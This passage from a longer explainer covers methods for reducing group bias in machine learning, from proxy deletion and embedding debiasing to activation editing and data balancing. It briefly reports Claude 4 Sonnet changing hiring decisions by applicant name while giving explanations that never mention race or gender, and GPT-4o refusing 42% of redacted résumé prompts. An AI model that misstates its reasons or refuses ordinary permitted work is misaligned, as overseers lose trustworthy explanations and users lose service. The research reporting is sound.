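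The second model, which includes race, was more equal across the two groups and better for Hispanic patients. However, most of the narrowing came from missing more recurrences among white patients, which is not an improvement, and the margins of error were wide. Still, a hospital that removed race to make its predictions fairer would have chosen the model that served Hispanic patients worse.

### Finding proxies, and what it costs to delete them

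If deleting the attribute isn't enough, engineers can also delete its proxies. To find them, they can train a second model to predict the attribute from the remaining inputs and see which inputs it relies on. This requires data on the attribute, so a company that avoided collecting it for privacy reasons can't run the test.

A second model shows only that the inputs can stand in for the attribute. To see whether the main model uses them that way, engineers can train it with and without the attribute and compare the weight on each input. In the hiring example, living in the north has a weight of 0.18 when the model is trained without the group and zero when the group is included, so district was purely a proxy. Tschantz warns that this comparison can mislead when two inputs are equally informative, because some training methods split the weight evenly between them and others put it all on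 one, more or less arbitrarily.

De-Arteaga and colleagues combined both ideas. They found that "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the words that best revealed gender in the scrubbed biographies, and that the occupation model gave "women" more weight once the pronouns were gone. This is substitution in Tschantz's sense, and it suggests deleting those words as well.

It is hard to decide when to stop deleting proxies. In the hiring example, deleting district closes the gap completely because the model then predicts 0.45 for everybody, but it also leaves the employer with no way to choose between applicants. In Reid and O'Callaghan's data, experience is a proxy for gender and also the only evidence of suitability, so deleting it would leave that model with nothing to base its predictions on.

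In the biographies, so many words are correlated with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete them all. *TaCo* (2023) calculates that a person's occupation alone is enough to guess their gender correctly at least 62% of the time in this dataset. Even with perfect editing, a model that always predicts the occupation correctly would therefore reveal at least that much about gender.

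Clues in a résumé are also hard to remove. A program can blank out a languages field, but removing clues from ordinary sentences often means cutting the whole passage, which the applicant may need to show what they have done. When Chen and Xiao made their models choose between two résumés, with no ties allowed, the models tended to prefer a résumé with an additional-information section to the same résumé without one, so an employer who cuts such sections would have to cut them for everyone.

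Medical scans are an extreme case, where Banerjee and colleagues could hide race from their models only by degrading the images, often well beyond the point where a radiologist could still make a diagnosis. They recommend checking medical models directly for racial bias and training them to produce equal results across races, which requires knowing each patient's race.

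## Removing group information from a model's internal encoding

Engineers who can't delete every clue to group membership from a model's inputs can try to remove the information from its internal encoding, the lists of numbers into which the model converts a résumé or an X-ray. Numbers are much easier to edit than sentences. Concept erasure means editing them with the aim that nobody can recover a chosen attribute, such as gender, from the result.

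### Embeddings, activations and directions

A word embedding gives each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector. A computer learns these numbers by analyzing which words appear near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

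The differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic, applied to an embedding trained on Google News, completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "homemaker".

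The difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" is a direction, and a word's position along it indicates how strongly the training text links the word to women or men. Among occupations in the Google News embedding, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were furthest towards "he".

Modern language models start from word vectors and recompute them in dozens of layers, based on the surrounding words. The numbers in those layers are called activations. "Nurse" has one vector in an embedding, but its activations differ between "the nurse smiled" and "to nurse a grudge". Activations also contain directions for gender and race. Engineers usually find these by averaging the activations for many inputs from each group and subtracting one average from the other.

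### Measuring the associations

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a psychological test to embeddings. In the original, people sort words as fast as they can, and a quick response suggests that two ideas are linked in their minds. The version for embeddings replaces response times with cosines. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as typically white and typically Black American names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. A single word's association is

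$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

This is positive if the word is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

In an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, white names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41 out of a maximum of 2. This was nearly as large as the effect for flowers against insects, 1.50. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81.

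The embedding had also absorbed facts. Across 50 occupations, the association between an occupation's name and women correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in that job in the United States. It is therefore difficult for an engineer to remove the prejudice and keep the facts, because the embedding stores both in the same way.

### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the first well-known method for debiasing an embedding. They took ten pairs such as she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, calculated the difference within each pair, and found the direction *g* that best summarised the ten differences. They then made two changes to the embedding.

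The first, neutralising, removes the gender component from every word that should be neutral and rescales the result to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

The second, equalising, makes the two words in a pair such as she–he differ only in gender. If μ is the average of the pair and ν is that average without its gender component, the two words move to

$$\nu\pm\sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

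A two-dimensional toy embedding shows why the method needs both steps. Its first number represents gender, with positive values for female, and its second represents everything else.

| | nurse | she | he | Similarity of nurse to she | Similarity of nurse to he |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| After neutralising | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
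| After equalising | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.70) | (−0.71, 0.70) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralising alone leaves "nurse" closer to "he", because "he" happens to have more of the second dimension. Equalising fixes that.

Someone has to decide which words are gender-neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed 218 words that are gendered by definition, trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million terms, and treated the rest as neutral.

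The method did well on their own tests. They generated 150 analogies for she–he and asked ten people to judge each one. Debiasing cut the share that most judges called stereotyped from 19% to 6%. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. Equalising loses some real distinctions, such as the fact that people say "to grandfather a regulation" but not "to grandmother" one.

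### Gender in a word's neighbours

In the toy example, every neutral word ends up at the same point, (0, 1). The real embedding had 300 dimensions, so removing one left 299 to tell words apart. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that the remaining dimensions still contained most of the information about gender. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

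They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly female before debiasing and the 500 most strongly male, and had a program sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without any gender information. The clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original lean of 88.9%, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

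Another method, which trained an embedding from scratch to keep gender in a single number that could be removed, did no better. The clusters matched for 85.6% of the words, and the classifier classified 96.5% of them correctly.

These figures cover only the most slanted words. Some of the clustering reflects ordinary meaning, since nurses and caregivers do similar work regardless of gender. But a model that screens résumés can use the clusters whatever their cause. If it learns from past decisions to prefer words from the male cluster, it will disadvantage women even though no single word points to "she".

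### A debiased embedding can make a classifier worse

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) tested the method in a working classifier. They used the online biographies from *Bias in Bios* to train a neural network that predicts a person's occupation. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men whose occupation the network predicted correctly. They also trained a separate classifier to guess the person's gender from the network's last internal layer.

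| Word vectors | Correct occupation | Average gap between women and men | Correct guess of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Original, with gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Debiased | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strongly debiased | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

Debiasing widened the gap because, as Prost and colleagues explained, it made gender easier for the network to identify. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and each has a small, erratic gender component. Added together, these components obscure the clear signal from the few gendered words, such as "she" and "his". Bolukbasi's method removes the gender component from the neutral words but deliberately keeps it in the gendered ones.

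Strong debiasing removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she", and gives both words in a gendered pair the same vector. It worked about as well as deleting gendered words from the text and lost less accuracy. Both steps were again needed, since removing the direction without merging the pairs left a gap of 10.3 points, larger than the gap with no debiasing.

Removing gender from an embedding only where it doesn't belong works for analogies but backfires in a classifier. An engineer therefore can't judge an edited embedding without testing the system that will use it.

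### Erasure with a guarantee

Later researchers wanted proof that a classifier could find no remaining group information. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gave an exact condition for this in linear models, which score an input by multiplying each of its numbers by a weight and adding the results. A linear model can learn nothing about group membership from a set of vectors if and only if every group has the same average vector.

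The reason is that a linear model's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If the groups have the same average vector, they get the same average score whatever the weights. Under any of the usual training objectives (strictly, any convex one), the model then can't do better than giving everyone the same score. If the average vectors differ, some choice of weights will do better than that.

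LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest edit that makes the averages coincide:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. *W* rescales the space so that the data varies equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part along which the group averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, this removes only one direction. In one experiment on parts of speech, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while an older method that removed directions one after another deleted 360 without fully erasing the part-of-speech information.

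Belrose and colleagues also tried LEACE on the biographies, using vectors from BERT, a Google language model. Afterwards, a linear classifier predicted gender no better than guessing. When they ran their existing occupation classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men fell from 19.8 points to 8.4. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 15.8 points. Most of the original gap was back even though the data as a whole contained no linear information about gender, which is disappointing for a method with a mathematical guarantee.

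### What linear erasure can't guarantee

LEACE doesn't guarantee protection against nonlinear models. Suppose after erasure one group's values on some measurement are all 0, while half of the other group's are −1 and half are 1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE's condition of equal averages holds. But a model that uses each value's distance from 0 can identify everyone's group.

Neural networks can learn rules like that. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to vectors from four image models for 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured how well a classifier could still detect the erased attribute using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new pictures, a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90, so an engineer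 who checked only the first score would wrongly think the attribute was gone.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, no practical edit can hide an attribute from every nonlinear model and still leave the vectors useful.

A second limit, which applies even to linear models, is that two groups can have the same average vector overall but different averages among people with the same correct label. In a set of biographies, for example, the average vectors for women and men can match while those for female and male surgeons still differ. This is probably why the gap came back in the refitted occupation classifier.

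He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are correlated. Their main case was a hospital's chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a perfect detector gives 1 to a collapsed lung and 0 to a healthy one. Its average score is 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal, and one way to do that is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every patient with a tube. A collapsed lung then scores 0.23 if the patient has a tube and 1 if not.

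The experiment had a similar result. Erasure lowered a linear detector's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and the detector became worse at finding treated cases than untreated ones. Erasure also left much of the private information in place, since a classifier could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis.

The alternative from He and colleagues removes only the differences between groups within each diagnosis. It reduced the loss for the linear detector from 0.176 to 0.042, but the neural network could still detect the tube about as well as before. On the facial attributes, it helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly linked. It also needs both labels for every example used to fit it.

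Even ordinary LEACE requires a group label for each person. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) proposes a way to erase group information from written profiles without these labels. Its main experiments remove 50 directions. Removing more can reduce bias further, but it can also remove information the main task needs.

### Anti-bias prompts and realistic hiring tests

Many companies now screen job applicants with a language model and tell it not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether such instructions work and compares them with editing the model's activations.

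A counterfactual test used 111 real résumés from information technology, changing only the name to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. The model's output was a decision on whether to interview the applicant. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of principles.

The instructions worked in the simple version of the test, where the four open-weight models had racial gaps of under 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in interview rates across the main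 results was about 12 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Meta's page includes phrases about wanting people from all backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks removed them all, but the gap stayed about the same.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the prompt included Meta's details, asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear. The gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

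Reading the models' reasoning didn't help either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its explanations gave ordinary-sounding reasons, and none mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks also edited anonymous résumés to mention an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this result alone doesn't prove that race was the reason.

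### Moving activations to the midpoint

The alternative is to change the activations while the model reads the prompt. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps, separately for race and gender, at every layer:

1. They fed the model short artificial scenarios about people from two groups and averaged its activations for each, giving **r**₊ and **r**₋.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction **u**.
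3. They measured where each group's average falls along **u** and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model read a résumé, they moved its activations **v** to the midpoint at every word or piece of a word.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$b_d=\tfrac12\big(\langle\mathbf r_{d,+},\mathbf u_d\rangle+\langle\mathbf r_{d,-},\mathbf u_d\rangle\big),\qquad \mathbf v'=\mathbf v-\sum_{d}\big(\langle\mathbf v,\mathbf u_d\rangle-b_d\big)\,\mathbf u_d$$

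where *d* is race or gender and the angle brackets measure how far a vector extends along **u**. If the groups' averages are at 5 and 3, the midpoint is 4, and activations at 5.5 and at 2.7 both move to 4. Karvonen and Marks first tried the simpler edit of setting the value to 0, but this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Zero may be far outside the range those models normally use, whereas the midpoint lies between two ordinary values.

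The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case and under 1 point in most. It also worked on the college résumés, even though the directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways. This is quite good evidence that race had caused much of the college gap, and that the edit does more than hide names.

Most of the models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the simple tests where there was no bias to fix, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

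The study covered only two races and two genders, in one line of work, and mostly without detailed job descriptions. The models it tested were also old by late 2026. Only someone with access to a model's internal numbers can make the edit, so an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet would need the developer to do it.

Erasure doesn't always generalise this well. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier study in which Nguyen and Tan tried to remove racial information from two smaller models. This roughly halved the bias, but the method worked poorly on prompts with different wording.

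### Evidence from 2026

Newer work supports the finding about prompts. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, under men's and women's names, to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models scored résumés with women's names higher by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore the name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, though the bias fell somewhat in GPT-4o and rose in Llama 3.3.

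Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. It worked much better than tests of anonymised résumés with varied hobbies and languages would suggest, but here only the name differed. Redacting the name also unexpectedly triggered GPT-4o's content filter, and the model refused 42% of the redacted prompts. Hoffstedde and colleagues didn't test changing the model's activations.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined the internal activations of a model that already seemed fair. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B, with each pair differing only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. Approval rates didn't differ by race, but the difference between the two groups' average activations grew steadily through almost all of the model's 48 layers.

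To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the activations in the middle layers. This reversed nearly all the decisions in some conditions. Pushing applications with white names towards the Black average changed many decisions, while the opposite push changed few. In another model, Qwen2.5, the pattern was the other way round.

Tripathy and Buckmann used between 5 and 40 times the natural difference, so the experiment doesn't show that race affects ordinary decisions in this model. It does show that the model still encodes racial information that it doesn't use. They also found that adjusting the prompt or retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters could bring out the bias. This is some support for erasing the information instead of relying on the model not to use it, at least where somebody might tamper with the model or prompts vary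 a lot.

### Whose neutrality?

In 2017, Crawford objected to scrubbing to neutral mainly because of the choices it requires, rather than for technical reasons. Gizmodo quotes Crawford asking who gets to choose which terms to remove, and "Do we assume neutral is what we have in the world today?" If so, Crawford asked, how would engineers account for years of discrimination?

Embedding debiasing raises these questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that their list of gendered words was subjective and said that each application should ideally have its own. For example, "nursing" is gender-neutral when it means the profession but not when it means breastfeeding, and "rabbi" is gender-neutral only in congregations that accept women as rabbis.

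Bolukbasi and colleagues also had to choose what neutral meant, and chose equal distance from "he" and "she". Someone who took the present workforce as neutral would leave "nurse" closer to "she", because most nurses are women. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that such associations might be useful statistics in special cases, but recommended the debiased version because of the risk that software would amplify stereotypes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were more sceptical of removal and argued that systems should compensate for prejudice instead. A company that publishes one embedding for everyone can't satisfy both a historian, who needs the associations to study old attitudes, and a recruiter, who needs them removed.

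The best reply is that people can define neutrality for a narrow task. An employer can require that the same résumé get the same answer whatever name is at the top, without settling how close "nurse" should be to "woman". Karvonen and Marks take roughly this position. They aim to neutralise the effect of race and gender on a decision, and accept that the model may still encode which jobs people associate with women.

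This is convincing for an allocative harm with a clear decision to test. It helps much less with a representational harm, such as how a chatbot depicts nurses in a story, because there is no fixed right answer to hold constant.

Even in hiring, somebody still chooses the groups, and moving activations to the midpoint between Black and white applicants may not help an Asian applicant. The definition also assumes that the résumé is a fair record, which it wasn't for the women in Reid and O'Callaghan's invented hiring data. An employer would need information about gender to correct for the women's shorter experience, but erasure would have removed it.

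## Balancing training data across groups

Balancing training data uses information about groups instead of removing it. Engineers change how many examples from each group a model learns from, or how much each example counts, and then train the model as usual. They need to know people's groups only during training, so an employer can balance its records by sex and still leave sex out when it scores new applicants.

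### Four methods

The most obvious method is to collect more data, such as photographs of more dark-skinned women. This is usually slow and expensive, but it is the only method that adds new information about people. Engineers can also resample the examples they already have, discarding some from the larger groups (subsampling) or repeating some from the smaller ones (oversampling). Reweighting, which OpenAI used to correct DALL·E 2's filtered data, keeps every example but changes how much each one counts in training.

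Engineers can also generate synthetic examples. For a table of job applicants, a program can take two similar people and invent one in between. Given two hired applicants with four and six years of experience, it might add a third with five. For photographs, engineers can use an image generator.

With any of these methods, someone has to decide what should be equal. Equalising head counts would change nothing in the hiring example, because the records already contain 1,000 people from each group, and the employer still hired 60% of A and 30% of B. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that equalising the sizes of the groups, or the numbers of hired and rejected people, doesn't break the link between group and outcome. To break it, engineers have to balance the combinations of group and outcome, such as hired applicants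 from B.

### Weights for the hiring example

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each person in group *g* with outcome *y* the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Here P(g) is the share of records from group g, P(y) is the share with outcome y, and P(g,y) is the share with both. The numerator is what P(g,y) would be if group and outcome were unrelated. For example, half of the employer's records come from B and 45% of all applicants were hired, so hired applicants from B would make up 22.5% of the records if group and hiring were unrelated. They make up only 15%, so each gets a weight of 1.5.

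| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 600 | 0.75 | 450 |
| A, rejected | 400 | 1.375 | 550 |
| B, hired | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |
| B, rejected | 700 | 0.79 | 550 |

Both groups now have a hiring rate of 45%. District no longer predicts hiring either, because the weighted number of hires in the north is 480 × 0.75 + 60 × 1.5 = 450 out of 1,000, and the south has the same. If the records included the applicants' schools and sports clubs, those proxies would become useless too. The engineers wouldn't have to identify any proxies, a big advantage over deleting them one at a time.

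This works because those inputs predict hiring only through their correlation with group membership. A test of job skills that predicted hiring within each group would still be useful after reweighting. If one group tended to score higher on the test, the model could still select a larger share of that group, so the weights don't guarantee equal selection rates.

For training programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the records to match the weighted totals, removing 150 of A's hires and duplicating 150 of B's. One version, preferential sampling, removes and duplicates the applicants closest to the borderline, on the theory that prejudice is most likely to affect close cases.

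### When the labels are wrong

If the two groups were equally suitable, the weights correct the totals. But the suitable people from B whom the employer turned down are still labelled "rejected", so the model learns to reject people like them. If the employer judged everyone correctly, the weights introduce an error.

Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the labels, which they call massaging. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap in hiring rates multiplied by the sizes of both groups and divided by the total number of applicants. Here that is 0.3 × 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 150, so they would relabel 150 of B's rejected applicants as hired and 150 of A's hires as rejected. They choose borderline cases, which they find by ranking people with a model trained on the same records.

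In the hiring example, this could backfire. If the ranking model favours northerners, group B's new hires will nearly all come from the north, and most of the hires group A loses will come from the south. The hiring rate becomes 65% in the north and 25% in the south, so a model that uses district will favour group A even more than before.

In their own experiments, massaging and preferential sampling reduced the gap especially well, with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers measured accuracy against the original labels. When those labels reflect discrimination, a fairer model scores lower for disagreeing with them. Crawford made this point more generally shortly before the 2017 keynote, in Microsoft's *Debugging data*, saying that training datasets "will always bear the marks of history".

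### Simple balancing compared with group DRO

Balancing is easy, so it is a good baseline for more complicated methods such as group DRO, which trains a model to do well on the group where it performs worst. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared balancing with these methods on four tasks. Each group was a combination of the correct label and another attribute, such as blond men. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

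| Method | Blond hair | Bird type | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO had the best average only because it did so well on the sentence pairs. On the other three tasks, it and simple balancing differed by less than the margin of error, and subsampling trained about seven times faster.

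Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. The hair dataset has 162,770 training pictures but only 1,387 of blond men, so the subsampled model was trained on 5,548 pictures, or 3.4% of the data. It still did better on its worst group than the model trained on all of them.

Discarding 97% of the data can help because it removes a shortcut. In the full dataset, 94% of blond people are women, so a model can do quite well by treating signs that someone is a woman as signs of blond hair, then memorising the exceptions. This shortcut doesn't work when there are equal numbers of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. In principle, reweighting also removes the shortcut but, like group DRO, it has little effect once a large network has memorised its training examples. Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling is more stable than reweighting, which requires engineers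 to be careful about when to stop training. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a simple classifier, discarding data can help the worst group when extreme values are fairly common.

Idrissi and colleagues question the usual advice to just collect more data, at least when the aim is to help the group on which a model performs worst. More pictures in the same group proportions would leave the shortcut in place.

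They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. When they chose models by average accuracy instead of using group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. An organisation that can label only a small part of its data by group should therefore probably use that part to choose between models.

### Balanced pictures and unlabelled clues

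Balancing does much less when the pictures contain clues that nobody has labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models to name the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the actions in imSitu, another collection. They used only pictures of people, and the models didn't have to predict gender.

They then trained a second program to predict the person's gender from the correct labels alone. It often could, because some objects and actions appear more often with one gender. Next they had it predict gender from the model's output. If the output reveals more about gender than equally accurate labels with random mistakes would, the model has amplified the association.

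Finally, they discarded pictures until each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women, and trained new models.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Pictures of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Gender guessed from correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
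| Gender guessed from model's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

After balancing, the correct labels predicted gender barely better than chance (50%), yet amplification stayed the same. The likely reason is that COCO labels only 80 kinds of object. If children often appear in cooking pictures but are unlabelled, a model can learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. Because women appear with children more often than men do, the model will then label too many women as cooking.

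Balancing COCO did make the model's output reveal less about gender overall, but some of that may be because the model was worse. Balancing removed nearly three quarters of the training pictures, and the model's score for naming objects fell from 54 to 43 out of 100. Wang and colleagues got much lower amplification on COCO by training the model to remove gender information from its internal encoding. Amplification was 4.6 points with this method alone and 2.5 when they also balanced the data.

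Schrouff and colleagues reproduced the problem in an artificial setting where they knew every clue the model could use. Their model classified handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. They replaced the top of each picture with red or blue noise and made the colour match the answer most of the time. On test pictures where colour and answer were unrelated, worst-group accuracy was 38%. Balancing the combinations of colour and answer in the training data raised it to 84%.

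Then they added a green cross whose position also tended to match the answer, and balanced only the colour. Worst-group accuracy was 56%. In another version, the colour depended on both the group and the answer, and the balanced model got almost every picture in one group wrong. They recommend working out what causes what before balancing anything. This is good advice, but it's much easier to follow for coloured digits than for photographs of people cooking.

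### Models that match pictures to text

In the largest test of balancing, *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained over 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, each on a billion captioned pictures. To balance the data, they discarded about 10% of it, chosen so that men and women appeared equally often and gender was unrelated to occupation in the rest.

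The researchers measured two biases separately. Representation bias is a general lean towards one group, such as preferring the label "man" for pictures that contain no evidence either way. Association bias is a link between a group and something else, such as men and the word "pilot". Balancing the data reduced both. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data the model saw, so using balanced data for only the final 10% of training had a large effect. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. An engineer who inherits a trained model can therefore greatly reduce the general lean with a short period of extra training on balanced data, but this won't do much about occupational stereotypes.

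A model might link pilots with men through unlabelled clues, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. To address this, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also balanced gender against a list of proxies, such as "computer" and "briefcase", suggested by a language model. This reduced representation bias further in some models but made association bias worse, probably because the data couldn't satisfy so many requirements at once.

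In a final experiment, they trained SigLIP, a newer kind of model, on ten billion better-filtered examples. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation on one set of faces, the gap between how often it chose the man and the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, or from a split of roughly 69–31 to 65–35. This is real progress, but the stereotype is still strong. On two other sets of pictures, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 and from 28.4 to 20.5.

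Balancing had few drawbacks in that experiment, and the model became slightly better at recognising objects and matching captions. In the earlier experiments, balancing had improved object recognition but worsened caption matching, because the discarded examples disproportionately showed people.

### Who is in the face datasets

Resampling and reweighting can't help if a dataset contains hardly anyone from a group. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years a standard test of face recognition, has about 13,000 pictures of 5,749 people, according to UCF's *LFW*. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an estimate that it is 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One well-known system scored 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or gender. If the test had that racial mix and every mistake involved people who weren't white, the system's error rate for them would be about 16%.

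The way people collect faces contributes to this. Most large collections use software to find faces in existing photographs, so any dark-skinned faces the software misses never enter the dataset. The US government avoided such software for a later dataset, IJB-A, and aimed for geographic diversity, but 79.6% of the people in it were still lighter-skinned.

For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built a more balanced collection of 108,501 faces in seven racial groups, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They labelled a random sample of about 7,000 faces, used it to estimate the racial mix of each country's pictures, and adjusted how many they took from each country. Eventually they stopped taking pictures from the United States and Europe.

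A model trained on FairFace classified gender in pictures from other sources with an accuracy gap of less than 1 percentage point between men and women, and between white and non-white people. A model trained on a version of Labeled Faces in the Wild had a gap of 32 points between men and women. FairFace is much bigger, but models trained on only 9,000 or 18,000 of its pictures also beat those trained on the other datasets, so size doesn't explain the whole improvement. Collecting better data works very well when the only problem is that the training data has too few people from some group.

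### Sony's FHIBE

Most face datasets consist of pictures that people never agreed to provide. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people pictured agreed to this use and described themselves. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony then tries to replace the picture. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage.

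FHIBE is for testing models, not training them, and it isn't evenly balanced. About 45% of its pictures come from Africa and 4% from Europe, compared with an estimated 3% and 34% in COCO.

Across eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies, models tended to do best on young people, lighter-skinned people and people of Asian ancestry. They tended to do worst on people over 50, darker-skinned people and people of African ancestry. But there were many exceptions, and one face detector did best on a group of women of African ancestry.

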